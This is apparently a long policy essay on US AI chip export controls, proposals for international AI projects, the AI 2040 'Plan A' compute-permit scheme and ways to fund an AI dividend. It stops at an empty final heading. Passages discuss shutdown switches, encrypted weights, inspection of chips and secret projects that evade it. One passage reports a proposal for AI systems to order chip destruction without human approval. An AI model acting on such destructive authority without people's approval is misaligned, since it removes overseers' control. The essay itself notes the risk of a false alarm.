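The United States alone decides who may buy most AI chips, though no group of states restricts their supply today. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because those chips depend on American designs and technology.

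In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accepted American security conditions. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, were each limited to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 unless buyers qualified for special approval. These limits were the closest any government has come to national quotas for compute, but they never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce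 the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The US government meanwhile began to charge companies for permission to sell AI chips to China. In August 2025 it reportedly agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips there for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved Nvidia's stronger H200 for 25%, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms. A company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American users, and the exports must not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment.

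The testing rule makes the 25% easy to collect. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States for testing before they go on to China, and the government charges a tariff when they arrive. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for American data centres, research and most other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for other countries. Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, says the tariff writes the earlier bargain into law. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money on imports.

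So far the scheme has raised little money. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips, on which 25% would be about $600 million. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because Beijing limits imports to keep a market for Chinese chips. In the textbook model of a cartel, buyers take whatever they can afford, but China, the largest foreign customer, has chosen to buy less than it could.

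The newest restrictions, issued on 16 November 2026, cover rented chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or 21 other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in place if a foreign data centre starts renting them to such companies. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting rules. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that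 rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's figure was two-fifths. On either estimate, the rule closes a large gap if officials can enforce it.

American policy differs from a cartel mainly in that it restricts who gets chips, not how many are made. Nvidia can sell to other customers what it cannot sell to China, so the controls slow Chinese developers without slowing AI as a whole. The United States also keeps the tariff revenue rather than sharing it with the other countries in the supply chain. Because it has made no commitments to anyone, it can change its policy at any time, and it did so four times in the 22 months after the diffusion rule.

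ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) mentions a proposal by some in Congress to compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. That would bring more suppliers under one policy, but they would be forced to join and would get no share of the proceeds. OPEC had trouble holding its members to agreements even though they joined voluntarily.

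### Belfield's bargain: chips in return for safety rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using the same control over chips to get other countries to regulate AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety standards, check that companies met them and help member states benefit from AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the chip-producing countries would sell leading chips in large numbers only to countries that met the agency's standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with the atomic agency's safeguards.

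The agreement would start with a registry of leading chips, which could be compiled from the reports of six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Next, each holder in the supply chain would become responsible for any chip it lost, and auditors would make random checks. Chips might later transmit their location or stop working without regular approval. Members would not refuse to supply countries outside the agency until the last phase. Belfield expects the refusal to hurt those countries because chips go out of date too quickly for them to rely on a stockpile for long.

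The agreement sets no limit on total supply, so a country that complied could buy as many chips as it could pay for. Members would earn no extra profit from scarcity and would not have to divide up the market. The remaining temptation would be to sell to a country that doesn't comply, but other members would have a good chance of noticing because so few companies make each component.

A more serious weakness has appeared since 2024. Belfield argued that the agreement would offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the controls at the time did not. The January 2026 licensing rule gave China some access on conditions that protect American supply and screen out forbidden users, but it required no commitment on AI safety. If Washington sells access for a quarter of the revenue, it has less to offer China in exchange for safety rules.

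Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier AI together. It would be based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries receive work and aircraft in tiers that reflect what they contribute. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, they would scale up and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. In Belfield's own judgement, this design ranks above a purely private or purely American project for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility. Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

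### An Intelsat for AI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is more specific about ownership. It proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites together. Members' votes in Intelsat depended on their investment. Intelsat's first agreement was interim, and the AGI project's would be too, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

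The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If profits followed ownership, a profit of $100 billion would be divided like this:

| Owner | Share | Part of a $100 billion profit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $52 billion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | $15 billion |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% | $23 billion |
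| All countries in good standing | 10% | $10 billion |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it doesn't attack members or train frontier models without permission. Half of the last share would be split equally among countries and the other half in proportion to population. In this example, the population half comes to about 60 cents for each person on Earth.

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Companies can own shares but cannot vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the American 52% would amount to 68% of the votes, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold. The founders' consent would then be the only check on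 the United States, but the draft treaty text in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement.

The project would also have physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This should make the weights much harder to steal, but it would offer less protection if a government seized a data centre while a model was running, because the chips need usable weights to run it. Soldiers in the building could also try to disconnect the shutdown switch.

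Members would stop training frontier models on their own, and anyone who wanted to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP would need permission. The project itself would train models three or even ten times larger than companies otherwise would. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but hopes it would give the project a long enough lead to pause for months at dangerous moments. Supporters of Scher's treaty would presumably find this tradeoff reckless. It depends on the project using its lead to slow down, and the country that holds 52% of the shares may prefer not to.

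Washington would get help with the costs, priority for scarce chips and access to foreign researchers. The allies could also threaten to withhold lithography machines or start a rival project. Forethought admits that governments are far from considering such threats now, and expects the threats to become plausible only if leaders believe that AGI is close.

### A project without the superpowers

Middle-sized countries could also build frontier AI without the United States. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that these countries must otherwise either depend on foreign models, which the supplier could cut off, or fall behind. The memo's 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several Oxford researchers.

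Their economic argument is that countries should share the cost of training a model because it stays the same however many of them use it, whereas the cost of running the model grows with the number of users. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster for it will cost over $20 billion. No single member could easily afford this, but a group might. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and hope to recruit many of them.

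The group's weak point is compute. Abecassis and colleagues list five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Half a million H100s would be about 3% of the world's AI compute in 2026. Even if the chips were three times as fast, the group would have less than a tenth of today's total, which is still growing. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members would need to invest much more, and they cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that came near the frontier with less money. It is more believable that the group could come near the frontier too than that it could lead.

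Members would still depend on American chips. Belfield considers a similar project as a fallback for allies that the United States shuts out, and notes that the Netherlands and the East Asian producers could contribute the supply chain. But Belfield doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would defy Washington, because they rely on American military protection. The idea may be more useful as a threat to get better terms in an American-led project.

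### Power, prices and the countries left out

A cartel or a single project would give a few actors control of a very powerful technology. Forethought takes this danger most seriously, and its founders' vote and shutdown switches would limit that control if they survive negotiation. Belfield's project would have weaker safeguards, because the United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners. The partners' main protection would be the right to withdraw, which would no longer protect them once the project had a decisive model on American soil. The middle-power plan would spread control more widely, but it would add another developer to the race, making a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

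Poorer countries do badly under most of these designs. A compute cartel would owe them nothing. Belfield's agency would have a duty to share benefits, but Belfield expects the chip agreement to draw the old complaint against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it divides the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not. Forethought calls its own list of founders unjust to most of the world's population and defends it only on the grounds that it is feasible. Forethought's plan does at least promise a definite share, 10%, but it gives board seats to countries that have supplied more than 1% of the investment, so a country with only free shares would have no seat on the board to defend them.

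A cartel would be the worst arrangement for buyers because its purpose is to raise prices. In the two-state example, moving from competition to a cartel costs buyers 2,400. The members gain 1,600 of that, and nobody gets the other 800, because buyers go without capacity that was worth more to them than it cost to supply. Belfield's agreement should raise prices much less, since it leaves total supply unchanged. Forethought's proposal promises countries in good standing cheap access to the project's models, but it doesn't list pricing among the major decisions. The United States could therefore set prices with its own votes, and as majority owner it would receive most of the profit from high prices. A middle-power project would help buyers by giving them another supplier.

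All of these plans must also account for China's efforts to make its own chips. HotHardware reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that export restrictions had spurred Chinese innovation. Huang wanted to sell to China, but his claim has some other support. Chinese chips dominated the home market by the time the first H200s arrived in August 2026, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. However, that market was closed to the best foreign products, so a large share of it is weak evidence of high output, and Epoch AI's figures put Huawei's output for 2026 at under 4% of Nvidia's. Singh also reports research by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that they are not legally allowed to import.

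For now, China seems to get around the controls more than it replaces what they block. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling relatively insignificant and Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away. The finding on smuggling no longer holds, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about a third of China's compute. The finding on self-sufficiency may still be right. Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it would support its chipmakers even if the United States sold freely, so looser controls might not slow those chipmakers much.

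Forethought proposes inviting China to buy shares in the project and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would then have no founder's vote. The offer is most valuable to China while its chip factories are far behind. If they catch up, China could decline and supply chips to the countries that the project had shut out.

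## How would compute permits pay for a citizens' dividend?

Under a cartel, the extra income from scarce chips would go to the cartel's members. A government could instead sell a fixed number of tradable compute permits and pay the proceeds to its citizens. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group directed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed plan of this kind, "Plan A", in *AI 2040* (July 2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

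Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good choices in it, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The story is therefore weak evidence that the US government would do any of this.

### Agreement, chips and research

In the story, Washington decides in the late 2020s that it cannot slow AI alone without losing its lead to China, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate it together. China accepts because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie to losing. Both governments declare their computing capacity, and developers stop training new models during the negotiations. Training resumes in January 2030, although AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says the pause would continue if the safeguards were not ready. With no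 world regulator, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

Inspectors from both countries would work in the chip factories and make sure every new chip went to a monitored data centre. They would trace older chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large sites. The group expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips. Public records cover far fewer, so the estimate assumes that governments can see the companies' own records. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites open to the other country's auditors. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

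Companies would also have to publish their algorithms and training methods, though not their models' weights. They would then have less reason to race for algorithms they couldn't keep secret, and outside experts could object to dangerous work before it goes far. But companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could copy. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, suggests large government subsidies to make up for this.

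Plan A would slow the development of new algorithms, because cheats could use published ones too. Most progress would come from additional chips, which inspectors can guard. With plenty of chips, developers could also use safer methods that need more computing power, such as making a model reason in readable text. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop larger training runs altogether. Under Plan A, the two governments would instead raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until the systems matched top human experts in the mid-2030s. Those systems would then work on safety for several years before anyone built a more capable one.

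### A limit on growth

Millions of expert-level AI systems would transform the economy even during this pause. In the story, American output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033. Growth that fast could upset the balance between the two countries. If America's output grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years.

The members therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors can watch it, and limit the production of chips and robots. According to a review titled *Plan A by AI 2040*, production may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, which is nearly 300 times the world's AI compute in 2026. Rodriguez and Cox describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year, but they apply it to the whole economy, which may grow more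 slowly than the stock of chips.

Each new robot or chip would need a permit. In the story, companies want far more robots and chips than the caps allow, and a robot permit costs around $200,000.

### How an auction sets the price

Suppose three companies each want to install one block of chips. After paying for hardware and electricity, company A expects to earn $90 million from its block, B $70 million and C $40 million. Without a cap, all three would install their chips, and a permit would be worth nothing.

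Now the government offers only two permits and raises the price until two bidders remain. C drops out at $40 million, which sets the price that A and B each pay.

| Permits for sale | Who builds | Price of each permit | Government revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B and C | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | A and B | $40 million | $80 million |
| 1 | A | $70 million | $70 million |

The $80 million raised by the auction is scarcity rent. The auction leaves A with $50 million of the gain and B with $30 million. If better AI doubles what every block can earn, the price of each permit also doubles, from $40 million to $80 million. By the same logic, a price of $200,000 for a robot permit means that companies want to deploy more robots, each of which would earn about $200,000 above its cost while the permit lasted.

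Companies could trade permits afterwards. If a block became worth $100 million to C, it could buy B's permit for between $70 million and $100 million, and the total number of blocks would stay the same. B would keep the profit from the resale. Citizens get a share only if the government sells the permits initially. If it gave them to A and B because they already owned data centres, chips would be just as scarce, but the two companies would keep the whole $160 million.

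The auction also needs competition. If C agreed not to bid, A and B would pay nothing for their permits. Such collusion is a practical worry because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A minimum price would help, but to set it, officials would have to guess what the permits were worth.

A cap raises money only if companies want to build more than it allows. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, companies would never reach a fourfold limit, so the permits would be worthless and there would be no dividend. The plan assumes that AI-run factories will push growth well past the limit. The AI Futures Project calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and acknowledges that mainstream economists expect economic growth to stay near 3% a year. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects American economic growth of 30% to 60% a year, but thinks that robot permits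 would cost even more than $200,000 if the plan's assumptions were right.

### Who gets the money and who gets the permits

Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* describes the last step, in which governments auction the permits and use the proceeds to fund the dividend. In the story, every American receives the dividend, which replaces wages that most people no longer earn. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work.

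The figures for 2032 are roughly consistent. According to the reviewer, the dividend in the story is $45,000 that year. Permits for 80 million robots at $200,000 each would bring in $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. If permits were permanent, the government could sell only the roughly 60 million it added that year, which would bring in about $35,000 per person. Chip permits would add to the revenue. But all these numbers come from the same forecast of explosive growth.

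Other countries would agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers without a real vote and calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" because few could do much with AI on their own.

Each country would have its own cap, but it is much less clear how countries would agree on the sizes. In the plan's figures, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. Robots would be harder to divide because China already has more of them. The reviewer notes that equal caps per person would shrink China's lead, while caps based on current numbers would preserve it, so one side would object either way. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political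 Feasibility* that the deal as a whole has the same problem, because China would be attracted by the time to catch up, which Washington would be least willing to give.

The two sides would also have to define a robot. Chips can be measured in operations per second, but there is no common unit for a warehouse arm and a humanoid. The AI Futures Project lists this as an unsolved problem and is open to replacing the robot cap with another limit on growth.

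A larger gap is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode set in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until China gives in. The critic objects that states sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by force, and would hesitate to let a rival cripple their economies if they didn't know the rules.

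One of the plan's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that openness plus improvised bargaining would still be better than the present. That may be true for safety, but a permit market needs more structure. A company bidding for a permit has to guess how many more the government will issue next year, and it will bid less if that number depends on a phone call between two presidents.

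### Data centres as hostages

Building so many chips would also be dangerous, because if the deal ended, each country could use them to race towards superintelligence much faster than before. The plan would address this through "mutually assured compute destruction". America would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which China could easily overrun, and China would build its own in Canada. The host countries would receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy.

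If the deal broke down, America could not defend its chips in Mongolia, so it would destroy them before Chinese troops arrived. China would do the same to its chips in Canada. Tom Davidson adds, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that the chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. Each side would keep a reserve of chips in cold storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. After a breakdown, both would restart from roughly their old positions, and neither would keep a decisive advantage from the years of cooperation.

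Countries willing to host the data centres could be hard to find. If planners chose Canada because the United States could easily invade it, Canadian voters might not welcome thousands of Chinese data centres, especially once they learned the reason for the choice.

### How likely the authors think it is

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and the world avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to Russian roulette with everyone's lives but considers the alternatives worse. *Five Counterintuitive Insights* gives its co-author's estimate of the chance of a great future as 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, and 20% if nobody slows down. These are personal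 judgements by people who spent a year on the project.

*How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's later proposal for a more modest start, suggests that the United States might regulate its own companies first and invite China to join later. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. The group expects the rules to slow Chinese developers too, since they learn partly from American models. The rules would govern how companies use compute they already own, so they would raise no money for a dividend.

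### Could a secret project win?

A government might sign the deal, hide some chips and build superintelligence alone. The team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. In 2026 that would be about 85,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform roughly 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, enough to reach even the loosest cap in the treaty proposals. The legal projects would be far larger, however. In a reply to readers of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan says a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal.

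Better algorithms could close that gap, and the plan would publish them. The co-author estimates that a secret project could use 38% of all progress under full transparency, but only 7% if isolated auditors alone saw the research. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, which would let a project make up a thirtyfold shortfall in just over three years. For the shortfall to last ten years, the algorithms available to cheats could improve by no more than about 40% a year. The calculation is rough because matching the companies of 2029 would not yet produce superintelligence. But it means that the plan has to slow algorithmic research a great deal while making the results public.

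The scenario gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of success. The co-author's overall estimate is around 20%, which includes cases where a project is only on course to overtake the legal ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that cheating would benefit China even if the secret project would probably fail, because the deal slows America either way. However, China would get that benefit from signing the deal, even if it didn't cheat. Cheating adds a small chance of victory and a risk of discovery, which could end a deal that was helping China catch up. A government that expected the deal to collapse anyway would be more tempted to cheat.

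### What if the deal collapses?

The co-author thinks collapse is a bigger danger than cheating. A colleague on the team estimates a 50% chance that such a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, or nearly 7% a year if the risk is constant.

Davidson argues that Plan A would make a collapse much more dangerous. Compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that once AI systems do AI research, each tenfold increase in compute makes that research about five times faster. At that rate, a final race to superintelligence that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The group's latest estimate is six times faster per tenfold increase, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8, so the speed-up by 2040 could be from 150-fold to 4,000-fold.

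The deal then depends on whether governments would destroy the chips, and Davidson doubts that they would. If China caught America cheating and enforced the deal, it would lose its own data centres too. It would also lose its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise both sides could soon rebuild. China would go from having more than half as much compute as America to having only a tenth as much. America might already have copied its best models to safety. The threat is credible only if Chinese leaders and all their successors believe that a fast race would probably end in disaster for them as well.

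Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could order the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy most of the world's industry.

The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* is less worried about speed, and argues that the danger depends mostly on how well people understand AI safety when the race restarts. Years of research under the deal would improve that understanding. The point is fair, but developers would still need time to apply what they had learned, and a two-week race would leave them very little.

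Davidson would therefore start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that seemed safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that the economy already relied on. This argument seems strong. The AI Futures Project itself lists a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms among the scenarios worth writing, and says it would be easier to enforce. The dividend could continue under a freeze. The government would have no new chips to license, but it could sell annual permits to run the existing ones, and better software would make those permits more valuable.

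### Government power over the economy

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects many reactions to the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Ramez Naam calls the plan's proposals well-intentioned but "profoundly authoritarian", and thinks they violate the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for free speech and privacy.

Privacy is the most concrete part of this complaint. Inspectors need to see what the data centres are doing, and in the story nearly all work runs through them. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers with a guarantee that nobody stores their requests. Another 100 million could offer a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion, about 99.9% of the permitted capacity, would offer none. People could not avoid the monitoring by running an advanced model themselves, because the plan bans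 developers from releasing the weights.

The author who answered this critique said the plan would still work with far more protected capacity and without the ban on open weights. The author also argued that the alternatives are worse, since they would leave powerful AI with fewer companies and countries and show the public less of how it works. The concession on protected capacity and open weights is useful, but each government would still want to read the traffic, and the threat of destruction that protects the deal's other terms does not protect privacy.

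Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the fear that people would need a licence for a phone or laptop by pointing out that the rules would cover AI chips that cost about $40,000 each. Mowshowitz adds that free countries already accept heavy restrictions in wartime, medicine and taxation, and that many people who call chip controls tyrannical don't expect superintelligence at all. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar point in Mowshowitz's collection. He argues that the critics are right if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but that every other plan is even more naive if superintelligence is likely by 2030. He does not know which is true.

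The permits would also give governments power over how much work machines could do, because officials would choose the number of robots. Nearly everyone would depend on the resulting payments. Auctioning the permits is safer than letting officials choose who gets them, but officials would still write the rules on who may bid.

### Would a full halt be safer?

The paper also describes a "Plan S", under which all major countries would stop improving frontier AI for years or indefinitely. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future so far, but expects people and AI systems working together on safety to settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. His main hope for Plan A is that it would alarm world leaders into switching to a halt.

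The AI Futures Project takes the halt seriously but expects it to fail eventually. The American–Russian START treaties lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a few. During a long halt, secret projects would have more time, and better chips and algorithms would let smaller groups build dangerous AI. If the race is going to restart, the organization wants expert-level AI systems to have done as much safety research as possible by then.

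According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a halt is better than Plan A if the deal would last and more capable AI would either add little to safety research or bring more danger than help. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and such AI is both useful and safe.

But the deal's fragility is also an argument against Plan A. The team itself estimates that the deal has about an even chance of breaking down or degrading within ten years, and by 2040 the world would have up to 10,000 times as much compute as at the start. The co-author gives Plan A a 95% chance of a great future, against 50% for a ten-year slowdown with crude compute caps, but this doesn't settle the question because the comparison is between a well-run Plan A and a badly designed slowdown.

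Plan A has a clear political advantage over a halt. Under a halt, voters would give up growth to avoid a danger that many of them doubt, while Plan A would pay them every year. Buteau argues that the deal would depend on the dividend for political support. A government could also charge for the use of existing chips during a halt, but it would have less to pay out because growth would be much slower.

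### Would governments loosen the cap?

The most profitable cap may be unsafe, and it loosens as demand grows. Suppose better AI doubles what each block in the three-company example can earn, and a fourth company that would earn $75 million enters the market. Two permits would raise $160 million, but three would raise $225 million, so a treasury that relied on permit income would want to sell the third.

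The plan strengthens this temptation by tying the dividend to compute production. When most people live on the dividend, most voters gain if the country builds more chips. The AI Futures Project expects industry to put tens of trillions of dollars of pressure on governments to avoid regulation. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that Democrats would want low robot caps to protect jobs and Republicans would want high ones to create wealth. But few jobs would be left to protect once only 8% of Americans are employed.

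Neither country could raise its cap alone without breaking the deal, but the two could agree to a looser cap if it would bring both of them more money. Each could reduce this temptation by letting safety officials with no claim on the revenue set the cap, and by paying a dividend that did not rise with each year's sales. Voters would then have less reason to demand more chips, but also less reason to support the deal.

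## What else could fund an AI dividend, and how much would each person get?

Permit sales raise money only while a cap keeps chips scarce, and no government has set such a cap. An AI dividend in the next few years would therefore need another source of money. Split evenly, $200 billion a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $590, or each of the world's 8.3 billion people about $24. These figures and those that follow count children and ignore the cost of making the payments.

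| Source | What it draws on | Who pays first | When money arrives | Main way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tax | Price of AI chips | Data-centre owners | At purchase, before the chips earn anything | Install the chips abroad |
| Electricity tax | Power used by data centres | Data-centre owners | While the chips run | Move abroad or use less power |
| Token tax | AI use | Sellers or their customers | With each sale | Run a free model on one's own chips |
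| Public shares | Company stock | Existing shareholders | When companies pay dividends | Stay small, or start the company abroad |
| Voluntary pledge | Shares or very large profits | Shareholders | When the terms of the pledge allow | Never sign |
| Profit tax | Income above costs | Shareholders | Once a company makes a profit | Report the profit in a low-tax country |

### Taxes on electricity, chips and tokens

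According to Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the electricity that data centres use and giving the money to displaced workers. Electricity is easy to meter, but such a tax would raise little. If each H100-equivalent in the United States draws 2,000 watts, including its share of the building's electricity, America's AI chips would use about 215 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is probably too high, since newer chips do more work per watt. Even with this high estimate, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise only $6 per American. A tax of ten cents would roughly double a typical industrial bill and raise about $63 per American, if data centres didn't reduce their electricity use.

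A chip tax would be simple to collect because few companies sell AI chips. The US government already takes a quarter of licensed chip sales to China. A 20% tax would raise $20 billion, or $59 per American, for every $100 billion that American data centres spent on chips. But owners would pay the tax before they knew whether the chips would earn anything, and they would owe the same amount even if the data centre failed.

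A token tax would depend on how much people use AI. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a language model reads and writes. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has introduced a bill to tax them. As Casar points out, AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers, so they have most of the records they would need for the tax. The bill would not pay a dividend. If AI caused mass unemployment, the revenue would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

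A fixed charge per token would tax cheaper models at a much higher rate. One dollar per million tokens adds 10% to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 200% to one that costs 50 cents. Developers could also redesign their models to pack more text into each token and so reduce the charge. A percentage of the price avoids both problems, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) favours a surcharge at the point of sale. But some AI use involves no sale. A bank that runs a freely available model on its own chips buys no tokens, and neither does Google when it uses its own models in its search engine. Tax officials would have to estimate the value of that use or leave it untaxed.

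### Bridgewater's $600 billion

The largest estimate for a token tax comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Its executives think a 35% tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*. Hedgeweek and HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) both take the figure from the New York Post, and neither specifies whether it is a yearly amount or a total.

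If the figure is a yearly sum, each American's share would be about $1,760, but companies would have to sell $1.7 trillion of AI services a year, more than 5% of current American output. If it is a total for the four years from 2027 to 2030, each American's share would average $440 a year and require yearly sales of about $430 billion. Until the question can be settled from Bridgewater's own calculation, $440 is the safer estimate to use.

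Bridgewater's proposal would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens, rather than pay out cash. Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, argues that people would then own part of the economy and depend less on politicians' decisions about benefits. The income would build up slowly. Shares worth $440 that returned 4% a year would pay each person under $18 annually, so after ten years of such gifts each person would receive about $176 a year if share prices stayed flat.

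According to HedgeCo.Net, critics question whether officials could meter AI use and whether buying AI shares would amount to more public support for the industry. The second objection seems fair, because the government would tax AI use and then spend the revenue on AI companies' shares, which would raise their prices and benefit existing shareholders.

### A public stake in AI companies

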